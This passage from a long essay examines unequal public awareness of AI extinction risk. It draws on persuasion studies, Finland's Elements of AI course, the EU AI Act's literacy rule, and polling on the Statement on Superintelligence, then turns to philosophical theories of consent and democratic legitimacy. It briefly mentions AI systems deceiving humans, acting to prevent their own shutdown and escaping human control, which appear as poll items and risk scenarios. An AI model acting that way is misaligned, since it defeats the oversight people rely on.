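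| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their estimates the most, which looks like the opposite of the knowledge gap hypothesis, but they were not closing an existing gap in opinion. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to people's estimates. After the hour-long event, people who had been less familiar gave higher estimates than people who had been more familiar.

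Newcomers may have changed their estimates the most because the others had already heard the arguments and had nothing left to learn. Or newcomers may have overreacted to a skilled speaker, while the others were better able to judge the counterarguments. Kestin and Soares suggest something like the second explanation for the self-described experts, though only two of the ten changed their answers. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. But a persuasive talk can make people feel surer without making them better informed, and the survey did not test what anyone had learned.

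The familiarity scores are also uncertain because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and anyone surprised by the talk may have decided they had known little before it. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who had just spent an hour arguing that AI would kill everyone.

Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject before. The organizers had advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to subscribers to a bookstore's mailing list. Ninety-three percent of the 89 agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. As in Cincinnati, the information went mostly to people who already had it. The newcomers' response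 suggests that such a talk could change many minds in a less informed audience, but people who know nothing about a subject rarely go to a talk about it.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics fear that stories about extinction, even when they work, distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They assigned participants to see five news headlines with opening sentences about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that saw none.

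The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but because the experiments had a control group, they provide much better evidence than the Observatory's studies do that reading about extinction risk changes what people believe.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, it rose slightly among people who had read about extinction. The only result that supports the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had seen extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it disappeared when they tried again with 4,800 people. Every group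 in that last experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

The experiments show that individuals can worry about two things at once, but they don't establish whether institutions can deal with both. Legislatures have limited committee time, and newspapers and research funders face similar limits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, argues that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also little exposure compared with years of coverage.

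### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Another objection comes from people who take extinction risk seriously but think the public will not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want voters to press for stricter AI policy, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children.

They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against messages that contain them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve one another feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a teenager confiding in a chatbot instead of in the family.

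In October 2025, they tested this by showing 1,063 Americans short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages chosen at random from 18 and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people, if any, each message would get to act. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, and saying you would write to a legislator is easier than doing it. Still, the ranking agrees with Jain's finding that most people who expect extinction do not treat AI as a top issue.

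Trippenbach and colleagues were less successful in describing the trend. In 2025 they saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing, but the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause has more than doubled since April 2024. They also report that around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, while 57 percent in their own five-country survey were concerned about its effect on jobs. This suggests people can believe in both dangers about equally and still see only one as a reason to act.

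Concrete messages might do more to make awareness equal than messages about extinction. Concern about jobs was stronger among people with lower incomes, the group that has heard least about AI, and the Minnesota disputes of the 1970s showed that people follow an issue when they can see what they stand to lose. But Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that a campaign start with two other groups, which vote often, take part in civic life and already know about AI. One of them, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites," is more educated than average. Starting with these groups makes sense for a campaign that needs signatures, but it would give more information to people who already have plenty.

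Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to measures against the larger risks, but this also raises a problem of consent. A mother who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has not agreed to a limit on how powerful AI systems may become. If a government cited her signature in support of such a limit, it would be claiming her consent to something nobody had explained to her.

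### Informing and persuading

The studies above mostly measure persuasion, which means changing what people decide, and several of them count it as awareness. Informing people is different because it gives them facts and arguments they can use whatever they decide, though a good article may do both.

Georgiadis's study used the Observatory's scoring, which counted participants as more aware if their estimate of the chance of extinction went up, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or went down. Suppose a man begins with a guess of 30 percent, which he got from films. He reads the article carefully, notices that the argument depends on AI systems having goals of their own, doubts that they will, and lowers his estimate to 10 percent. He would count as unaffected, while someone who skimmed the headline and went from 10 to 30 percent would count as more aware, even though the careful reader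 learned more.

An unprompted mention of AI shows that a person connects AI with extinction, but not whether the connection comes from a computer scientist or from *The Terminator*. Quinnipiac's question measures worry, and the message test measures motivation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, reports that fear and a credible message did most to raise perceived risk, while support for regulation depended even more on convincing people that regulation would work. Campaigners can use these findings, but a frightening and credible message can still be inaccurate.

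None of these studies measured understanding. A test of understanding would need questions that believers and skeptics could answer equally well. Researchers could ask people to explain in their own words why some experts think humans might lose control of AI, and then give the best reply to that argument. They could add factual questions, such as whether any AI system has resisted being shut down in a test. Judges who did not know a person's opinion or education could score the answers, much as scientists did for newspaper readers in Minneapolis and St. Paul in 1968.

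To find out who learns, researchers would then assign people at random to read a case for taking extinction risk seriously, a case against, both, or something unrelated, and test them again a few months later. The sample would need enough people without degrees to compare them with graduates. The results would show whether campaigners should spend their money on clearer writing or on reaching more people.

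## Public courses on AI: Finland's free course and the EU literacy rule

A course on AI takes weeks, while a good article takes ten minutes to read, but a course can explain how the technology works and check whether people have understood. People have to sign up, though, and those who do may already know more than their neighbors, like the people the Cincinnati campaign reached.

In spring 2018, the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course that requires no programming or advanced mathematics. The first goal was to teach the basics to 1 percent of Finns, about 55,000 people. In December 2019, while Finland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union (EU), it offered the course to every member state and set a new goal of training 1 percent of EU citizens.

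### What the course teaches

The six chapters cover what AI is, problem solving, real applications, machine learning, neural networks and the impact of AI. According to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, each chapter takes 5 to 10 hours, so the whole course takes 30 to 60 hours. To earn a certificate, learners must complete at least 90 percent of the exercises and get at least half right. Heintz and Roos (2021) explain in *Elements of AI* that the course has no video because text is easier to browse and reread. Some of the 25 questions ask for written answers, which other learners grade before a teacher makes the final decision.

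Only one of the course's six chapters covers AI's ethics and social impact, and none is devoted to policy. A student could get every question in that chapter wrong and still earn a certificate by doing well on the rest. *The Elements of AI*, a course description from the Finnish university Metropolia, lists skills such as finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, calculating probabilities with Bayes' rule, and telling realistic AI from science fiction.

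Some of these skills are useful for judging risk. A person who understands probability can see why a safety test that catches 99 percent of dangerous systems may still raise mostly false alarms if such systems are rare. But the course's makers did not set out to explain the dispute over AI risk. Teemu Roos, the professor who leads its teaching, said in 2021 that AI was "not a robot revolution, but an everyday thing," and described the course as a kind of vaccination against hype. Skeptics of extinction risk would probably approve of that emphasis, and people who fear losing control of AI probably would not. Someone who earns the certificate probably knows roughly how a neural network works but may not have weighed the arguments on either side of that dispute.

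### Who signs up

By July 2026, more than 2 million people had registered for Elements of AI, but most of them probably didn't finish. In 2021, Heintz and Roos reported a completion rate of 11.9 percent worldwide and 19.4 percent in Sweden. Both rates are high for a free online course, since the average on the American platform edX was 3.1 percent. If the worldwide rate has stayed the same, about 240,000 people have completed the course.

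Even in Finland, the course has reached only a small part of the population. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment reports that more than 2 percent of Finns have attended it. In FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, the university's rector said that about 2 percent had completed it, which is hard to reconcile with the completion rates elsewhere. Across the EU, 244,902 people had enrolled by May 2021, or 0.055 percent of the population. One percent would be about 4.5 million people, more than twice the number registered worldwide.

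About 40 percent of participants are women, more than double the average for computer science courses, according to the course's website, Elements of AI. That is an achievement, but women are still underrepresented compared with the general public, for whom the course is intended. The imbalance varies by country. *Elements of AI* (2020), a Finnish project report, found that men made up 75 percent of French visitors to the course in October and November 2020, but 51 percent of Lithuanian visitors.

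A quarter of participants are over 45, much less than that group's share of European adults. But nearly 12 percent of participants in Europe were over 65, and the oldest of the Swedish students who sought university credit was 83.

Education matters most for the knowledge gap, but the project's 2020 statistics broke visitors down only by sex and age. An earlier survey of about 2,400 users found that roughly 40 percent had a university degree and 62 percent had a permanent job. About half of the respondents were Finnish, and others lived in countries as different as Sweden and India. The survey shows that the course reached people without degrees, but determining whether graduates were overrepresented would require a comparison with people of the same age in the same countries.

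Courses on harder subjects have attracted a narrower group. *Introducing Quantum Information and Computation to a Broader Audience with MOOCs* (2024) describes free online courses whose typical participant was a man in his fifties with a degree and a job in information technology, though only a minority of participants gave these details, so the true mix may have been different. Where a course is held also affects who takes it. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin that was open to outsiders but designed mainly for the university. Outsiders made up 25 of the 788 people who signed up. In some weeks, students' comments showed that the lecture or reading was too advanced for a broad audience.

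### The warning from *Sesame Street*

The makers of *Sesame Street*, an American television program that began in 1969, faced the same problem with much younger learners. They aimed to prepare preschool children for school, especially those from poor families. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Can children's television improve school outcomes?*, cite estimates that about a third of American children aged two to five watched regularly by January 1970.

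The first evaluators encouraged some children to watch but not others, then compared what the two groups had learned. Children who watched more learned more. According to Buckingham's *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, disadvantaged children who watched frequently learned more than advantaged children who watched less, which the producers took as a sign that the program was narrowing the gap. But this conclusion holds only if disadvantaged children do watch more. The evaluators also tested the skills the program had set out to teach rather than children's general development.

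In *Sesame Street Revisited* (1975), Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalyzed the data and argued that the program could widen the gap if better-off children watched more, even while it taught every viewer something. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, says policymakers then had to decide how much good it did for many children to learn skills earlier if the difference between social groups grew.

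Later evidence was more encouraging. The full study by Kearney and Levine compared counties with good and poor television reception, because reception didn't depend on how eager parents were for their children to watch. Children in places with better reception were more likely to be in the right school grade for their age, and the effect was larger in disadvantaged areas. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since children who would have been in the right grade anyway cannot improve on that measure. The results for later education and employment were inconclusive.

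In *Going forward*, Buckingham considers it close to a contradiction that a program available to everyone could narrow the gap. Kearney and Levine's results on *Sesame Street* suggest that it can, if disadvantaged children learn enough from the program to offset any difference in how much they watch. This may be harder to achieve with adults, because young children watch *Sesame Street* for fun, whereas a cleaner with two jobs would have to find 30 hours for a course about neural networks.

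### How equal benefits can widen a gap

A course's effect on each group depends on how many people in the group take it and how much they gain from it. Suppose a town has 1,000 graduates and 1,000 other adults. On a ten-question test about AI, graduates average 6 correct answers and the others average 4. A free course then adds 2 correct answers for everyone who takes it, whatever their education.

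| Who takes the course (invented figures) | Graduates' average | Others' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% of graduates, 10% of others | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Everyone | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% of graduates, 30% of others | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the graduates' average rises by 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 and the others' by 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, so the gap grows by 0.4. In general,

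change in the gap = (graduates' uptake × graduates' gain) − (others' uptake × others' gain).

If 30 percent of graduates and 10 percent of non-graduates take the course, each non-graduate who takes it would have to gain three times as much as each graduate who does to keep the gap from growing. That means six more correct answers per non-graduate, enough for a perfect score.

In the third row, everyone gains and the gap stays the same, as with equal learning from social media. The gap narrows only if less educated people take the course more often than others or learn more from it.

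The example also suggests that Elements of AI is too small to have changed Finland's knowledge gap much in either direction. If 2 percent of the town's adults took the course and all 40 of them were graduates, the graduates' average would rise by only 0.08.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The EU has taken a different approach by giving employers a legal duty on AI literacy. This duty, set out in Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since February 2, 2025. The Act defines *AI literacy* as the skills and understanding people need to make informed use of AI and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty falls on *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, which use AI systems in their work. It covers companies and public authorities of any size.

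In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to lift the AI literacy duty from companies and have the Commission and member states encourage training instead. It argued that a single rule did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones. Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise wording, which took effect on July 27, 2026, as Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

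| Version of Article 4 | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Ensure, as best they can, that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to train staff |
| Current, from July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy |

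The duty is therefore weaker but still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation of means," so an employer must make an effort but does not have to achieve a result. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The Commission and member states must help organizations comply, for instance by publishing practical examples.

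Employers can largely choose how they do this. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act requires neither standardized training nor certificates. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could breach an employer's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, are responsible for enforcement. Before the amendment, lawyers at CMS expected enforcement to begin in August 2026.

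Article 4 leaves out most of the public. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a deployer does not include someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A retired man who asks a chatbot about his medication gets no training under Article 4. A job applicant whose résumé an AI system screens gets none either, though the Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons." A warehouse worker is probably left out too if only her manager operates the software that sets her shifts.

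In the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026), Samuel Goodger objected to the Commission's proposal partly because nearly half of the EU population lacked basic digital skills. He cited a Dutch government model that had wrongly flagged more than 30,000 childcare benefit cases. The Dutch case is a good argument for training the officials who use such a model, but a weaker one for Article 4 as a way to inform the public, because even the original version did not require anyone to teach the parents whose benefits were at stake.

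The rule may also favor workers who are already better educated. If educated workers in Europe use AI more than others do, as they do in the United States, a duty to train the staff who use it will reach graduates first. However, Article 4 requires employers to take account of their staff's education and experience, so a conscientious employer could give more help to those who know less.

### Schools, workplaces and outreach

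There is little evidence on what people learn from these courses. Heintz and Roos reported completion rates and student satisfaction, and the Texas organizers used student surveys. Neither evaluation had a comparison group, so neither could show how much the course taught people, let alone whether graduates learned more.

The early *Sesame Street* studies suggest a better way to evaluate courses for adults. Researchers could choose workplaces or neighborhoods at random, offer everyone there a course with paid time to attend, and later test the whole group, including people who refused or dropped out. They could then compare the gap in scores between university graduates and other people in places with and without the offer. The difference would reflect both who took the course and how much they learned. Testing only those who finished would hide the effect of uneven uptake.

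Compulsory schooling does the most to equalize uptake, because every child in a class gets the lesson. The Commission's proposal left member states free to teach AI to the wider population through their education systems. But by the arithmetic above, lessons that help every pupil equally do not narrow the gap. To narrow it, schools would have to give extra help to pupils who start behind. School lessons also do not teach the parents who are voting on AI policy now.

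Employers can reach adults sooner, and paid training time removes one of the main obstacles to a long course. More than 100 companies in the Swedish program pledged to have staff take Elements of AI. *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong* reports that 120 employees of five Czech ministries and other institutions completed training based on the course. But workplace training misses retired and unemployed people, and it can be very short. MinnaLearn, the company that now runs Elements of AI with the university, sells employers a separate AI literacy course that takes less than an hour. That may be enough time to teach someone not to paste customers' data into a chatbot, but it leaves little time to discuss how governments should regulate AI.

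In the invented example, only targeted outreach narrows the gap when everyone benefits equally. Its effect depends largely on where organizers look for learners. The organizers of the Irish version of Elements of AI promoted it at an online technology conference, where about 300 people watched the main session. This costs little, but people at a technology conference have probably heard of AI already. Inviting people is not enough either, since less educated people in the German search experiment responded to encouragement but still learned less.

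For adults, the evidence therefore leans toward taught courses that recruit people with less education and give them time and help to finish. These courses would be offered through employers where possible, and through libraries or community groups for people without jobs. We infer this from studies of news, television and online searching, so governments should test such courses on a small scale before paying for them nationally. To prepare people to judge AI policy, the courses would also need to spend much more than one chapter in six on risk and regulation.

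## The demand for "strong public buy-in" and what consent requires

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence." *Superintelligence* here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the result controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in."

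People with little else in common signed the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Fortune (2025) also named Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows agreement across political camps, but it can't show what the public thinks, because people choose whether to sign.

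### What the poll counted as buy-in

Along with the statement, the institute released Bryson Gillette's poll *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which 2,000 American adults read a description of superhuman AI and said how, if at all, it should be developed. The polling firm classed people as "not bought in" if they answered "never" or wanted development only after confirmation that the technology could be controlled and made safe. It classed them as "bought in" if they favored developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm also asked 16 questions about what AI can already do and sorted people by their scores.

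| Views of superhuman AI, by quiz score | Not bought in | Ambiguous | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 49% | 20% | 23% |
| Moderate scorers | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| High scorers | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| All adults | 64% | 16% | 16% |

By this measure superintelligence clearly lacks public buy-in, but the 64 percent includes people with different views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said "never" and 34 percent said "only after confirmation of safety." The second group's condition is much like the statement's demand for scientific consensus. If scientists reached that consensus and these people kept to their answer, support would rise from 16 to 50 percent, or to 66 percent if the ambiguous group joined them. The statement gives no threshold, so nobody can tell whether either figure would be "strong."

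Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed more than the poll had found. Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He apparently counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible, a figure that also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But that group includes about 11 percent who were content with normal business processes, and some who weren't sure.

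The quiz is more useful for studying unequal awareness because its questions were closer to AI risk than Pew's questions about spam filters. Just under half of adults knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Fifty-three percent of high scorers were college-educated, compared with 22 percent of low scorers, an odds ratio of about 4. This comparison leaves out the 61 percent who scored in the middle.

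High scorers were 23 points more likely than low scorers to be "not bought in," with a margin of error of about 7 points. People who already feared AI may have guessed more easily that AI can deceive, but fear would not have helped them on other items, such as whether AI can experience genuine emotions. The difference doesn't show whether learning more would change anyone's mind.

Later polls differed on what the public wants. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that a larger majority supported a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not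 stop it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about.

The statement also doesn't specify whose agreement counts. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and an AI system that escaped human control would endanger everyone else too. A government could seek buy-in through a poll, a referendum, an election or a vote in the legislature, and these could easily produce different results. A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the condition almost word for word and also includes no test for whether it has been met.

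In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, recounts an argument over this vagueness. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement would look far less attractive once someone spelled out how to enforce it, since a worldwide ban might require a global body with almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball answered that child labor laws are much easier to carry out.

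Tegmark's comparison is a fair defense of calling for a ban without a finished law, but a weaker defense of leaving "buy-in" undefined, because buy-in would end the ban. Without a test for buy-in, opponents of superintelligence could keep the ban forever by insisting that support was not yet strong enough, and a government in a hurry could lift it after one favorable poll.

### Consent without words

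Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK." But philosophers set strict conditions for consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that people must consent knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily for their consent to count, and that they are then obliged not to interfere with what they agreed to.

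Few people have ever expressly consented to their government, so defenders of government by consent have relied on *tacit consent*, which people give without words. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws. He thought even "the very being of any one within the territories of that government" counted as tacit consent. In his view, people who have consented only tacitly are free to leave, and their obligation ends when they do.

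Simmons objected that nobody can consent without meaning to. He didn't deny that silence can express consent, and gave the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons thought that silence has this meaning only under five conditions:

- The members know that their consent is in question.
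- They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not cost them dearly.

If the chairman asked objectors to show their disagreement by cutting off an arm, their silence would mean nothing.

Ordinary silence about AI meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody has told a bus driver in Ohio that companies need her permission to build superintelligence, or given her a deadline for objecting. Locke's option of leaving wouldn't help her, because she would face a risk of human extinction wherever she went.

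Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) bases it on the absence of active dissent instead of on residence. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn, and argues that people consent expressly when they seek to vote. Unequal awareness of AI is a problem for both versions, because people can't actively dissent from a plan they have never heard of, and their ignorance would be good evidence against presuming that they agreed to it.

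A harder case is someone who could have known. T. R. Edward adapts the board meeting to imagine a member who has stopped listening. On Simmons's conditions, that member's silence is not consent, although he had the same chance to object as everyone else. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons adds that ignorance of crucial facts can stop consent from binding if the ignorance is not due to negligence. The inattentive member is arguably negligent, while a member whom the secretary forgot to invite is not. Much depends on whether a person who has heard little about AI risk is more like the inattentive member or the uninvited one.

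Simmons also rejects two substitutes for personal consent. A majority can't consent for everyone else unless they have already agreed to let it decide. And a government that argues fully rational people would accept its policy is only arguing that the policy is good. He makes an exception for cases like the unconscious accident victim, whom a doctor may treat because the victim would have agreed if able. That exception doesn't apply to a government that can still ask its citizens, so an estimate of what an informed public would think is not consent, though it may be useful for other reasons.

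### What democracies owe their citizens

If a policy needed the actual consent of every person, any one person could block it. Many democratic theorists therefore judge legitimacy by how a society makes decisions, and some of their standards apply directly to unequal awareness.

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) lists five criteria for a democratic process. Nearly all adults must be included, and members must be able to make their views known, cast equal votes, control what goes on the agenda, and gain what he calls *enlightened understanding*. This last criterion requires that members have, within reasonable limits of time, "equal and effective opportunities for learning about the relevant alternative policies" and their likely consequences.

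Dahl argued that people are equally well qualified to govern provided they have adequate opportunities to learn. He was answering an objection he anticipated, that this criterion is unnecessary because people who are equally qualified don't need to be informed and people who aren't shouldn't have equal votes. On his view, a society that gives people votes but little chance to understand the choice has failed to supply something their equality depends on.

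Dahl's criterion of agenda control raises a separate problem with AI. He imagined an association whose members had equal votes but could vote only on proposals that a committee of large property owners had approved. Similarly, a few companies decided to pursue superintelligence, and voters have mostly had to react.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the premise that people in any society disagree about justice, so no set of laws will seem fair to everyone. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that a society can still treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, by giving each an equal say and protecting basic liberties and an economic minimum. He calls this *public equality*. Under it, a person who loses a vote can see that her judgment counted for as much as anyone's.

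Christiano thinks an equal say is especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. Stakes in the danger of extinction are unusually equal because everyone could die, although the profits from AI would go to far fewer people. Unequal awareness weakens public equality because a vote is worth less to someone who can't tell which candidate's AI policy would put her at risk.

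Some of Christiano's critics think he gives too little weight to results. Cerovac argues in *The Principle of Public Equality* that if two procedures are equally fair, the one that produces better decisions should count as legitimate. Instrumentalists go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they judge an authority's legitimacy by how well it makes people fulfill duties they already had. An instrumentalist could accept an AI policy that hardly any voter understood, as long as it kept people safe.

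Deliberative democrats think legitimacy requires more than counting opinions. Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that it comes from how people form their views, not from views they already hold. Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, held that an outcome is legitimate if equals could reach free and reasoned agreement on it. A poll falls short of this even if all respondents are well informed, because none of them has to give reasons or listen to anyone else's. Lynn Sanders (1997) warned in *Against Deliberation* that discussion tends to favor people who already speak with confidence and authority, who are often the better educated. Randomly selected citizens' panels try to deliberate on behalf of everyone else, with skilled moderators to limit that advantage.

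### An argument from unequal awareness

Dahl's criterion provides the basis for an argument that current AI policy lacks proper authorization:

1. If a policy exposes everyone to a grave risk, it needs authorization from people who have had adequate and equal opportunities to understand that risk.
2. Current policy on advanced AI exposes everyone to a grave risk.
3. People understand AI risk unequally.
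4. Much of that inequality comes from unequal opportunities to learn.
5. Therefore, the authorization of current AI policy is defective.

Authorization here includes indirect authorization, in which voters elect legislators who then decide. Authorization can be defective without being void. For example, a defective election may still produce a government that people should obey while they try to improve the next one.

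Someone who expects AI to remain controllable will reject the claim about grave risk, and an instrumentalist will reject the demand for authorization. Bryson Gillette's quiz reasonably supports the claim that understanding is unequal. The claim about the causes of that inequality is harder to establish, and one of the objections below concerns it.

### Would the argument condemn nearly every law?

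If voters' ignorance makes AI policy defective, it seems to make banking law, aircraft safety rules and almost all other regulation defective too. One of Mowshowitz's readers made a similar complaint about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, asking whether any technology, from fire to cell phones, had ever met its conditions.

Dahl would reply that no state has ever fully met his criteria and none is likely to. He meant them as standards for measuring how well governments do. By those standards, nearly all policies are defective to some degree, and the degree matters most where the possible harm is greatest and hardest to reverse. Voters can replace the legislators who wrote a failed banking rule, but they could not do so if a failed AI policy led to human extinction.

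Defenders of the argument can accept that it condemns some past decisions. Dahl himself argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that control over nuclear strategy had largely passed from the democratic process to a small group of experts and officials.

But this reply singles out AI only if the danger is grave and irreversible, which is what people dispute. A skeptic who puts the chance of extinction near zero has no more reason to worry about consent to AI policy than about consent to banking law. The argument from consent therefore isn't neutral between people who disagree about the risk.

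### California's insurance votes

Voters may not need to understand a policy if they know who supports it. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated and partly conflicting ballot measures on insurance. The insurance industry backed some of them, trial lawyers backed another, and the consumer activist Ralph Nader supported the only one that passed.

*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) analyzed an exit poll that asked 339 voters in Los Angeles County how they had voted on ballot measures, what they knew about the measures' content, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew few details but did know the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters. Those who knew neither voted differently.

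The sample was small and came from one county, and people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the study seriously challenges the view that voters need to master the details. A voter who learns that the insurers oppose a measure learns something about its likely consequences, as Dahl's criterion requires, and does so within the limited time he allows.

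The same shortcut works less well for AI, because the industry's position is harder to read. Most Californians could guess that insurers wanted to avoid cuts to their prices. Mowshowitz recalls that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on competing to build more powerful systems. A voter who knew both facts could reasonably conclude either that the industry wanted regulation or that it didn't.

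People also differ in whom they would trust on AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, high scorers on the quiz most often chose international scientific organizations, while low scorers most often chose the technology companies developing it. One in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 35 percent of people who had never used AI. If the least informed voters follow the companies and the best informed follow scientists, using shortcuts will not lead both groups to vote the same way.

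### Public aims and expert means

Another objection is that citizens need only decide what they want, and can let experts work out how to get it. Christiano defended a division of labor like this in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Passengers can choose where a ship should go without knowing how to steer it. On this view, voters could tell their government to keep AI under human control and let engineers and officials decide which tests to require.

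The *Statement on Superintelligence* roughly divides the work between scientists, who would judge whether development was safe, and the public, who would decide whether to go ahead. This makes the demand for public understanding more realistic, because the public wouldn't have to evaluate safety tests, which hardly anyone could learn enough to do.

But what counts as "safely" depends partly on people's aims. Suppose scientists agreed that a new system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and an excellent chance of curing most cancers. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. No experiment could establish whether the chance of a cure was worth that risk. Voters would have to decide, or at least choose the people who decide, and to do so they would need to understand both the risk and the benefit.

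People also have to know about a danger before they can form an aim about it. A voter who thinks of AI only as a tool for writing emails may tell her representative to keep it cheap, without considering whether anyone could lose control of it. Scientists disagree about the size of the risk, so a government that defers to experts still has to decide which ones to believe. The division of labor reduces what citizens need to know, but they still need a basic understanding of what could go wrong and what they might give up to prevent it.

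### Having the chance to learn

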